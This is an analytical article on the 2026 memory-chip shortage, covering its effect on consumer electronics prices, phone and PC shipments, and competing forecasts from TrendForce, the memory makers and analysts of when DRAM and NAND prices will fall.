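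Only a company with money to spare can accept thinner margins for long. Framework sold the new modules below cost to keep customers happier, but said that absorbing the whole increase would put it at real financial risk. Apple can afford to hold its prices for longer. Reuters reported in January, in *Surging memory chip prices dim outlook for consumer electronics makers*, that Apple usually keeps iPhone prices steady between its September launches and had absorbed hundreds of millions of dollars in tariff costs the year before. By June, Apple was raising prices too. Tim Cook, then its chief executive, told The Wall Street Journal that it had tried to shield customers "but the situation has become unsustainable".

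Some companies have stopped making products. Pine64 stopped making its inexpensive Linux devices in August (List, 2026, *RAM And EMMC Prices Are So High*). The halt covers phones, tablets and single-board computers and will last until at least the middle of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pine64 halts all Linux hardware manufacturing through at least mid-2027*. Framework paused production of a 250 GB storage card in June because a new batch would have cost many times the original price. Phone brands are also cutting cheaper and mid-range models, according to DIGITIMES's *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines*.

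Design choices can save money on parts other than memory. Fairphone, a Dutch maker of repairable phones, launched a model with 12 GB of memory on August 18. In *Defying RAMageddon with the new Fairphone*, chief executive van Eck (2026) explains that the company reused the previous model's body instead of paying for a new one, and credits long relationships with suppliers for its access to chips. Van Eck presented the phone as proof that buyers did not have to compromise. But Fairphone has since raised its European list prices sharply because of DRAM costs, as Brecher reports in *Fairphone 6+ wird wegen DRAM-Krise deutlich teurer*. The design savings may have delayed the increase but did not prevent it. Some shops were still selling at the old price.

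Apple put an older iPhone processor in its cheapest laptop, the MacBook Neo. In June AMD brought back a gaming processor from 2022, largely because it works with DDR4 memory, which Consumer Reports describes as cheaper than DDR5. That advantage has probably gone for anyone buying new memory, since DDR4 now has a higher contract price per gigabyte than DDR5. The processor still makes sense for people who already own DDR4 modules.

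### Why cheap phones suffer most

Even a cheap phone needs a certain amount of memory to run its software, so memory makes up a larger share of the cost of parts in a cheap phone than in an expensive one. Van Eck told Reuters that the share can reach almost 60% in phones costing around $400.

Memory made up a much smaller share of the component cost of Apple's most expensive phones. According to DW, it was about 10% for an iPhone 17 Pro Max in September 2025, up from 8% for the equivalent model in 2020. Biju Nair, an executive at the device insurer Assurant, told the American television station KOAA that the memory in an iPhone 17 Pro or Pro Max cost about $39 and that an iPhone 18's would cost about $145.

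The table applies that increase, a factor of 3.7, to a hypothetical cheap phone whose parts used to cost $100. The iPhone's total comes from combining Nair's $39 with DW's 10%, so it is a rough estimate.

| | Cheap phone | Expensive iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, before | $25 | $39 |
| Other parts | $75 | $351 |
| All parts, before | $100 | $390 |
| Memory, after | $93 | $145 |
| All parts, after | $168 | $496 |
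| Increase in parts cost | 68% | 27% |
| Memory's share, after | 55% | 29% |

The difference is even larger in retail prices. If the cheap phone sold for $150 and its maker added only the extra cost of memory, the price would rise 45% to $218. Doing the same with a $1,100 iPhone would raise its price by less than 10%.

Reducing memory helps only a little. If the maker of the cheap phone cut its memory by a third, the parts would cost $137, still 37% more than before, and the phone would run worse. TrendForce's *Smartphone Market Bulletin* (2026) suggests that makers of entry-level phones may turn to salvaged or downgraded parts to stay in business.

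### Fewer phones and PCs

Forecasters initially underestimated the effect on phone sales. In November 2025 the research firm IDC expected shipments to fall 0.9% in 2026. It later revised this to 12.9%, and by August 2026 to 16.7%. Counterpoint predicted a fall of 2.1%, according to Reuters' *Smartphone Shipments Fall As Chipmakers Focus on AI Demand* (2025), then raised this to 12.4% in February 2026 and 13.9% in June. Pan and Hall, in *Global smartphone market faces record annual decline as chip crunch worsens*, report that the June forecast meant shipments of 1.08 billion phones, about 175 million fewer than in 2025. They add that the war in Iran had made the chip shortage worse.

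These forecasts depend on a very weak second half. Counterpoint found that shipments fell 6% in the first quarter, according to Android Central's *Smartphone sales are down, but Fairphone is having a breakout year* (2026). They fell 11% in the second, to the lowest level for that quarter since 2013, according to Ars Technica's *Apple and Samsung benefit as memory shortage pushes smartphone shipments to historic* (2026). If sales had been spread evenly over 2025, shipments would have to fall about 19% in the second half of 2026 to match Counterpoint's forecast of a 13.9% drop for the year, and about 25% to match IDC's forecast of 16.7%. Phone makers told DIGITIMES that the damage might be milder than expected, though they have an interest in reassuring investors and shops.

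Phone sales have fallen most sharply for small brands. ChannelNews' *AI Memory Crunch Smashing Cheap Smartphone Sales* reports that combined sales of Apple, Samsung, Motorola and Google phones fell 4% in one quarter of 2026, while sales of all other brands fell 45%. The figures probably describe the United States, where those four brands dominate. HMD, which makes Nokia-branded phones, has left the US market.

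ChannelNews also found that phones priced from $200 to $299 had almost tripled their share of sales. Samsung and Motorola had raised some of their budget prices, and an unchanged phone that goes from $190 to $210 moves into this price band, so the increase doesn't mean that buyers wanted better phones.

Fairphone is an exception. Its shipments rose 116% in the first quarter, but its 2025 revenue was only €73.3 million. At €500 a phone, that would be fewer than 150,000 phones, or about one in every 8,000 sold worldwide. A company that small can double its sales with an amount of memory that would be trivial for Xiaomi or Samsung.

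Hale (2026) reported in October that global PC shipments had also fallen, by 20% over 12 months (*The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*). Higher prices can keep a company's revenue up even when it sells fewer PCs. Dell's PC revenue rose 3% in the year to its latest quarter. If its shipments had fallen 20%, like the market's, its average price would have risen about 29%. Dell may have lost fewer sales than its rivals, in which case its prices rose less than that.

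### Samsung and Apple as buyers

Samsung makes both memory and phones, but its phone and network business made an operating loss in the third quarter while its chip division earned 106.5 trillion won. When Samsung puts its own memory chips in a Galaxy phone, it gives up what another customer would pay for them. If that price were $90, charging the phone business only $40 would leave the chip division with $50 less and the company as a whole no better off.

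Samsung can still gain customers while losing money on phones. Ars Technica named Samsung and Apple as the companies that benefited as phone shipments fell, since smaller rivals had more trouble getting memory and keeping prices down. A phone maker with profits from elsewhere can also use them to cover its phone losses while it waits for weaker rivals to leave the market.

Apple does not manufacture memory chips, but it buys enough of them to negotiate good terms. William Kerwin, an analyst at Morningstar, told Reuters in January that Apple was better placed than others because it bought at contract prices rather than the more volatile spot prices, but that it "isn't immune". Five months later Apple raised the starting prices of its MacBooks and iPads by $200. That is harder on people who buy cheaper models, since $200 adds 40% to the price of a $500 tablet but 10% to that of a $2,000 laptop.

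### Prices in the holiday season

Many products already cost much more when the holiday season began. Consumer Reports collected most of these increases in the summer of 2026.

| Product | Earlier price | Higher price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox Series X console | $650 | $800 | 23% |
| Amazon Echo Dot speaker | $50 | $80 | 60% |
| Framework 32 GB LPCAMM2 module | $439 | $800 | 82% |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | $2,000 | Nearly $5,000 | Almost 150% |

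Sony added $100–150 to the price of the PlayStation 5, and Nintendo raised the price of the Switch 2. Amazon also charged more for Fire TVs, Kindle readers and Eero routers. Some price increases have causes besides memory. The RTX 5090 graphics card, for example, is popular for running AI models, so demand for the card itself may also be raising its price.

The shortage affects even simple gadgets such as the Echo Dot. The contract price of a gigabyte of DDR5 rose by almost $20 between October 2025 and September 2026. A speaker uses a different type of DRAM and may need less than a gigabyte, but adding a few dollars to the cost of parts matters much more for a $50 product than for a $1,000 one.

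Holiday discounts can hide part of the increase. At 15% off, an $800 Xbox costs $680, which is still $30 more than its old full price. Consumer Reports still recommends waiting for sales such as Black Friday and buying refurbished devices or last year's models. It found the Galaxy Watch8 for $300 or less, while the newer Watch9 started at $380.

Prices also kept rising in November as companies ran out of memory they had bought earlier. On November 6 Framework raised the prices of its cheapest ready-built laptops and of its 16 GB, 32 GB and 48 GB DDR5 modules. It had kept the module prices stable for several months. Framework bases its prices on the average cost of the modules it has in stock. If a shop has 600 modules that cost $150 each and buys 400 more at $400, its average cost is $250. When it has sold all of those and restocked at $400, its average cost has risen another 60%, even though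 the market price hasn't changed.

The slower growth in contract prices late in 2026 would therefore take time to reach shoppers. Those who wait until after the holidays may also face higher prices. Lilly reported that Team Group expects some memory products to rise in price by 30–40% a quarter in early 2027. That is well above TrendForce's forecast of 10–15% for conventional DRAM in the last quarter of 2026, and Team Group benefits if customers buy early.

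Cars have become more expensive to make, but memory is only a small part of the reason. Edward Wilford, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Consumer Reports that a car now contains $100–300 of memory, compared with $50–100 five years ago. He estimated that all the extra costs of electronics, including suppliers' markups, could reach $2,000–3,000 per car. Memory accounts for at most $250 of that, which adds less than 1% to the cost of a $40,000 car, so carmakers can outbid phone makers for chips if they have to. After adjusting for inflation, new cars were slightly cheaper than at their 2022 peak, according to Patrick Manzi, chief economist of the National Automobile Dealers Association.

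### Who should have the memory?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, angered many PC owners by calling it "quite terrible" that so much DRAM sat in personal computers. One argument for this view is that personal computers waste memory. A laptop used for four hours a day leaves its memory idle for the other 20, while a data center can use the same amount of memory for one customer after another. If a server is busy for 20 hours a day, its memory is in use five times as long as the laptop's.

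But hours of use are a poor measure of what memory is worth to people. A laptop needs enough memory for its owner's most demanding task, even if that takes ten minutes a day. It also works without an internet connection and lets its owner keep private files at home. Someone who rents computing power from a data center still needs a device with some memory to connect to it. No one is likely to remove the chips from hundreds of millions of existing PCs, so in practice the dispute is about who gets new chips.

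Data centers are winning that contest because they can pay more and order years ahead. This suggests that AI companies expect to earn a lot from the memory, but it doesn't prove that they need it more. A student who can't afford another $70 for a phone may lose more by going without than a cloud provider would by having slightly less memory in each server. Dave Lee, a Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week's *RAM*, argued that consumers were bearing the burden "for AI giants' rush to build out their ambitions".

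Some device makers have blamed OpenAI for high prices. Framework charged $1,199 for a laptop graphics module with 12 GB of memory, twice the price of the 8 GB version. When a technology site pointed this out, the company replied, "Thanks @OpenAI", according to PC Gamer's *Feel free to start a laptop company*. It told another critic to start a laptop company and see what suppliers charged for GDDR7, the type of DRAM used in graphics cards.

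The extra 4 GB alone can hardly explain a price difference of about $600, or $150 per gigabyte. The 12 GB version may use scarcer chips, or Framework may have built the 8 GB version with parts it bought before prices rose. Even if OpenAI had bought much less memory, Framework would still have had to compete with other large buyers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

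## When the shortage may end: TrendForce against the memory makers

In late November 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for every kind of DRAM would start to fall in the first quarter of 2028. A month earlier, SK hynix had said the shortage would last until 2030, according to Herbst. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts TrendForce's view with the makers'. The two forecasts conflict less than that title suggests, because prices can start to fall while some buyers still can't get all the chips they want.

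### How TrendForce lowered its forecast

On July 30, TrendForce still expected supply to tighten in 2027 and prices to keep rising, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), a Japanese summary of its forecasts. At an event in Seoul on November 18, TrendForce predicted that price increases for general-purpose DRAM would shrink during 2027. The table uses the quarterly figures in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

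| Quarter of 2027 | Forecast rise on previous quarter | Price, if the fourth quarter of 2026 is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5–10% | 105–110 |
| Second | 3–8% | 108–119 |
| Third | 0–5% | 108–125 |
| Fourth | 0–5% | 108–131 |

On this path, DRAM would cost 8–31% more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. If the chips for a 32 GB DDR5 module cost $850 in late 2026, they would cost between $919 and $1,113 a year later. A plateau at that level would steady costs for PC and phone makers without lowering them. After a 31% rise, prices would have to fall 24% to return to their late 2026 level.

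On November 25 TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1.15 trillion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND. *Cuts to Chinese CSP Demand Expecting to Slow Memory Industry Revenue Growth*, TechPowerUp's copy of the release, puts growth over 2026 at 69% for DRAM and 29% for NAND, and says DRAM supply will stay tight throughout 2027.

The 69% is revenue growth, which is a poor guide to how fast prices will rise during 2027. TrendForce's totals for the first three quarters of 2026 come to $444 billion, and its forecast implies about $681 billion for the whole year, which leaves $236 billion for the fourth quarter. If prices and bit shipments stayed at their fourth-quarter levels throughout 2027, revenue for the year would be $945 billion, 39% higher than in 2026.

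On November 27, TrendForce extended its forecast into 2028, with two scenarios. In the base case, conventional DRAM prices rise more slowly through 2027 and may stop rising in the second half. Prices for all DRAM products then fall from the first quarter of 2028, as new capacity and newer process technology raise output and server shipments grow more slowly. In the pessimistic case, server makers cut their purchases further and companies throughout the supply chain use up their stocks. Conventional DRAM prices would then start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027 and fall faster in 2028.

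### Why Chinese cloud providers ordered less

Some Chinese cloud providers began cutting their 2027 orders for server DRAM early in the fourth quarter of 2026, and their orders for enterprise SSDs mid-quarter. According to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026), they did so because they had trouble getting AI processors, held large inventories, and were slow to make money from AI.

A cloud provider that can't get AI processors has little use for the memory and drives it meant to install beside them. US rules may make the processors harder to get. すまほん!! reports that the Commerce Department's export control bureau has restricted the supply of advanced AI chips to data centers that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Chip manufacturers also need the bureau's permission to supply restricted chips to Chinese designers.

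The large inventories are a big change from November 2025, when Chinese cloud providers were using up their memory stocks even faster than American ones, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). They have evidently bought more than they used since then. Some of those purchases were probably stockpiling by buyers who feared the shortage, and buyers with ample stocks can suddenly stop ordering.

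The DRAM cuts affected only orders outside long-term agreements. Customers with take-or-pay terms must pay for their chips even if they don't take them, so a fall in demand should appear first in orders without such commitments. North American cloud providers quickly took the DRAM that the Chinese companies no longer wanted, and total demand hardly changed. Many of these providers had been installing less memory per server than they planned, so they could use the extra DRAM without waiting for new processors or buildings.

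TrendForce's wider argument for a slowdown depends on events that may not happen. In a November 27 statement carried in 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), TrendForce said that DRAM purchasing had slowed only slightly and that the effect on demand was still unclear. Companies were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 because the US midterm elections might affect how fast data centers are built and Nvidia might change how it helps finance neoclouds, specialized AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

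Samsung played down the second risk. Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy for its chip division, told a Morgan Stanley conference on November 18 that neoclouds were only about 8% of the whole market. If he meant 8% of memory demand, that is still large relative to the forecast shortage. Losing all the neoclouds is unlikely, but it would cut a 13% shortfall in 2027, which is within SemiAnalysis's forecast range, to about 5%.

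권 also reports Elon Musk's warning that delays in starting data centers could leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital. A company that has paid for servers it can't yet power still owes interest on its loans, so a rental company with little cash would have to postpone its next order sooner than Amazon or Google.

### Why NAND may get cheaper first

TrendForce expects the average NAND contract price to stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027. It expects prices for every type of NAND to be falling by the second quarter, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. That would be about a year before DRAM prices fall.

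The Chinese order cuts affected NAND more than DRAM because North American cloud providers' additional orders for enterprise SSDs were not enough to make up for them. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that device makers can also reduce demand without selling fewer machines. A laptop maker that replaces a 1 TB drive with a 512 GB one buys half as much flash, and the laptop still runs the same programs, whereas halving its DRAM would make it noticeably slower. TrendForce expects many PC and phone brands to choose smaller drives in 2027 because they have used up the cheap memory they bought earlier.

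NAND output is also growing fast. TrendForce forecasts that manufacturers will produce 25–30% more bits in 2027 and raise their capital expenditure by 26.7% to $29.9 billion. They are stacking more layers of memory cells on each chip and making more chips that store four bits per cell, which hold a third more data than three-bit chips with the same number of cells. YMTC, which had 14% of world shipments in the second quarter of 2026, has started to be more flexible in price negotiations.

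If makers sold all this extra output, TrendForce's forecast of 29% more revenue would imply about the same average price in 2027 as in 2026. But prices rose steeply during 2026 and were still rising in the fourth quarter, when TrendForce expected an increase of 8–13%. For the two averages to match, prices would have to end 2027 well below where they started.

DRAM makers have less freedom to raise output because HBM uses so many of their wafers. TrendForce expects HBM4 to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. Because HBM needs three wafers to produce as many gigabits as one wafer of DDR5, a wafer of HBM4 would earn only as much as a wafer of DDR5 sold at $1.00 to $1.83 per gigabit, well below September's contract price of $3. If HBM4 prices end up near the bottom of the range, the makers will have a strong reason to use any uncommitted wafers for DDR5, and conventional DRAM could then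 get cheaper sooner than TrendForce expects.

### Memory's share of AI spending

Servers will account for more than 60% of DRAM demand in 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *DRAM連漲10個月 2027年伺服器需求佔比衝6成以上* (2026). That includes ordinary company servers, so the share of AI data centers alone must be lower. A market this dependent on servers is exposed to any cut in server orders. If servers took exactly 60% and their buyers ordered 10% less, everyone else would have to order 15% more to keep total demand the same, which PC and phone makers could not do.

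In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that the large cloud providers would spend 47% of their capital expenditure on DRAM and NAND in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also forecast that their total capital expenditure would grow 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. The table shows what those figures imply, with total capital expenditure in 2026 set to 100.

| Cloud providers' capital expenditure | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
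|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 47 | 102 | +117% |
| Everything else | 53 | 48 | –9% |
| Total | 100 | 150 | +50% |

The 68% looks too high. Cloud providers would have to spend less on buildings, power equipment, networks and processors in a year when they were building many more data centers and Nvidia's largest customers expected to pay over 15% more for servers with its chips. The figure also fits poorly with the November 25 revenue forecasts, in which the makers' combined DRAM and NAND revenue grows 56%, from about $1.01 trillion to $1.57 trillion. If cloud providers' spending on memory grew at the same rate, memory's share would be 49% in 2027. That spending will probably grow faster, since servers are taking more of the market. If cloud providers spent 20% more on everything else, memory's share would be about 58%.

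Morgan Stanley's forecast is closer to this range. In September it expected cloud providers' capital expenditure to be $1.2 trillion in 2027, with more than half of it going to memory, according to a headline on 第一财经.

Even if memory makes up 50% of a data center's cost, a 10% rise in memory prices makes the data center 5% more expensive, which gives cloud providers a strong reason to resist further increases. Providers with price ceilings avoid part of the increase, but those without them may have to build less.

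### What the memory makers and other analysts expect

Samsung said in October that it expected the shortage to last until 2028. SK hynix expects it to last until 2030, the furthest date given by any of the big three memory makers. Team Group expects supply and demand to balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, and HPE's chief executive expects supplies to stay tight until the end of 2028.

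Other research firms' forecasts are closer to TrendForce's. Counterpoint expects smaller price increases through the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices from about the middle of the year. Sigmaintell, a consultancy in Beijing, expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027. But it expects the memory market to keep growing through 2028 and possibly decline in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*).

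Two investment firms also became more cautious in November. Goldman Sachs sharply cut its share price targets for Samsung and SK hynix, even though it thought 2027 might be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years. EconoTimes' *GF Securities Lowers 2027 DRAM Price Forecast Amid Some China Order Cuts* (2026) reported that the Chinese brokerage lowered its forecast after the Chinese order cuts. GF still recommended the three big makers over other chip companies.

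TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* reports that GF analyst Jeff Pu expects DRAM to peak at $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and fall to $8 in 2028, though it could fall by as much as 75%, to $4, in the best case for buyers. The $16 peak is only 5% above the average that Counterpoint reported for the third quarter of 2026, so GF may be measuring a different mix of products. A price of $8 would still be almost twice what a common DDR5 chip cost per gigabyte in October 2025, and only the drop to $4 would bring prices back to about that level.

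| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | November | DRAM prices level in late 2027, falling from early 2028 |
| Counterpoint | November | DRAM prices stable from about mid-2027 |
| GF Securities | November | DRAM prices halve in 2028 |
| Sigmaintell | September | Much smaller shortage in 2027, possible market decline in 2029 |
| Samsung | October | Shortage until 2028 |
| SK hynix | October | Shortage until 2030 |

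### Small differences in growth, large differences in dates

All six expect growth or shortages to continue into 2027, so they disagree mainly about 2028 and later. Fairly small differences in assumed growth can produce that disagreement. Suppose DRAM demand in 2027 is 100 and supply is 87, and makers then raise output by 25% a year, about the rate Counterpoint projected for 2026. The table shows the result for different rates of demand growth.

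| Yearly growth in demand | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% short | 12% surplus | 28% surplus |
| 15% | 5% short | 3% surplus | 12% surplus |
| 20% | 9% short | 6% short | 2% short |

If demand grows 10% a year, the shortage is almost over in 2028, as in TrendForce's base case. At 20%, it lasts until 2030, as SK hynix predicts. Nobody can forecast the growth of AI that precisely three years ahead. The real market would also adjust more smoothly, since buyers order less when prices are high and makers cut production in a surplus.

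The makers can influence the outcome because they decide how fast supply grows. If they raised output by 20% a year instead of 25%, demand growth of 15% would be enough to keep the market short until 2030. *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025), from TrendForce's news service, which is run separately from its research team, reported that Samsung and SK hynix had told investment banks they were wary of expanding aggressively. SK hynix has since brought new buildings forward but plans to install machines only as demand requires. A company sure of a shortage until 2030 would probably be less cautious, but this caution also makes such a shortage more likely.

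SK hynix has other reasons to predict a long shortage. If customers believe the prediction, they will be quicker to sign five-year agreements and accept high price floors, and if investors believe it, they will value the company more highly. Its strongest evidence is that it has in effect sold its output through 2029, though customers were still discussing some of those purchases. But its agreements let prices follow the market within a range, so the company could sell every chip it makes in 2028 and still earn less for each one.

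TrendForce sells research to both buyers and sellers of memory, so it has less to gain than the memory makers from a particular forecast. It isn't completely detached, though, because it runs a trading department that buys and sells chips, and both sides can use its forecasts in negotiations.

TechInsights expects the big three to make about $1.3 trillion in free cash flow (the cash left after investment) from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. Roughly $300 billion of that would come in 2026, leaving about $1 trillion for the next two years. The makers could hardly earn that much if prices collapsed early in 2028, but they could if prices declined gradually from a very high level.

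### How accurate the forecasts have been

TrendForce badly underestimated the price rises of the past year. Conventional DRAM contract prices rose 45–50% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq (2026), several times what TrendForce first forecast. Its first forecast for the next quarter was also too low, and TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised it in February.

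| Quarter | First forecast | Last forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | 8–13% | 45–50% | 45–50% |
| First, 2026 | 55–60% | 90–95% | 93–98% |

Both first forecasts were almost 40 percentage points too low, but the last ones, made well into the quarter, were nearly right. TrendForce is therefore good at measuring what buyers and sellers are agreeing to now but less good at predicting what they will agree to in three months, and early 2028 is much harder to forecast.

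Those errors don't necessarily mean the new forecast is also too low. A forecaster that expects recent conditions to continue will forecast too low while price growth is speeding up, and too high once demand weakens. A year ago TrendForce kept raising its forecasts as cloud providers ordered more, but in November 2026 it lowered them because some had ordered less. This reversal makes the slowdown more believable, though one group of buyers caused most of the revision.

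The makers' record is mixed too. Micron correctly predicted in 2024 that HBM would help keep DRAM supply tight, and in December 2025 that the shortage would last through 2026. But it overestimated demand for PCs, phones and ordinary servers in 2023, and all three makers would have cut production sooner if they had foreseen that slump.

Willy Shih warns that new supply has ended every memory boom, and he expects that supply by 2028, which is a useful check on SK hynix's date. Unlike earlier booms, this one has five-year agreements with price floors, so the next decline may be slower than the last. But the agreements don't stop makers from building too much, and may encourage it by making investment seem safer.

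On this evidence, TrendForce's forecast of slower price growth in 2027 is more credible than its exact date for the first price fall. SK hynix's date of 2030 is possible, but only if demand keeps growing very fast or makers hold back new capacity for years.

### What to watch in 2027

The first good test will be contract prices for the first quarter of 2027. If conventional DRAM prices rise 5–10% and NAND prices stay flat or fall, that would support TrendForce's forecast of slowing price increases. If DRAM prices rise 20% or more, that forecast would already be wrong.

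| Event | Would favor TrendForce | Would favor the makers |
|---|---|---|
| First-quarter contract prices | DRAM up 5–10%, NAND flat or lower | DRAM up much more, NAND still rising |
| North American cloud providers' spending plans | Cuts, delays or fewer orders outside long-term agreements | Increases, with buyers taking any DRAM that others give up |
| DRAM makers' inventories | Growing stocks of finished chips | Stocks stay at a few weeks of supply |
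| Long-term agreements | Customers ask to delay deliveries or renegotiate | Customers extend agreements on similar terms |
| New cleanrooms | Makers install machines on schedule | Makers delay or slow installation |

North American spending is probably the most important of these. Other buyers wanted the DRAM that the Chinese cuts freed, but nobody else is large enough to take the chips if Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta cut their orders together. Their spending plans also depend on processors, electricity and loans. A pause caused by late power connections could reduce memory prices even if demand for AI kept growing.

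Spot prices had begun to fall by late November, but the declines were too small to prove much. On November 27 a 16 Gb DDR5 chip cost $60.33, down 0.7% from the previous trading day, and an 8 Gb DDR4 chip cost $42.71, down 1%. The price of 512 Gb NAND wafers had fallen 3.2% by November 23. すまほん!! reports that buyers of consumer DRAM were using up their stocks instead of buying more.

The DDR5 spot price was still 26% above September's contract price of $48. If contract prices rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter, that premium will shrink to between 9% and 14%, well below the 30–50% that Team Group reported at the start of November. A smaller premium would give sellers less reason to ask for another large increase. But spot prices also fell in March 2026 while contract prices rose sharply, so only months of declines, along with rising inventories, would show that the shortage was ending.

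When contract prices fall, price ceilings will make the average price fall less than the market price. Suppose half the buyers pay a ceiling of $10 and the other half pay a market price of $15, for an average of $12.50. If the market price falls 20% to $12, the first group still pays $10 and the average falls only 12%, to $11. Companies without long-term agreements paid the most during the shortage and would get the whole reduction.
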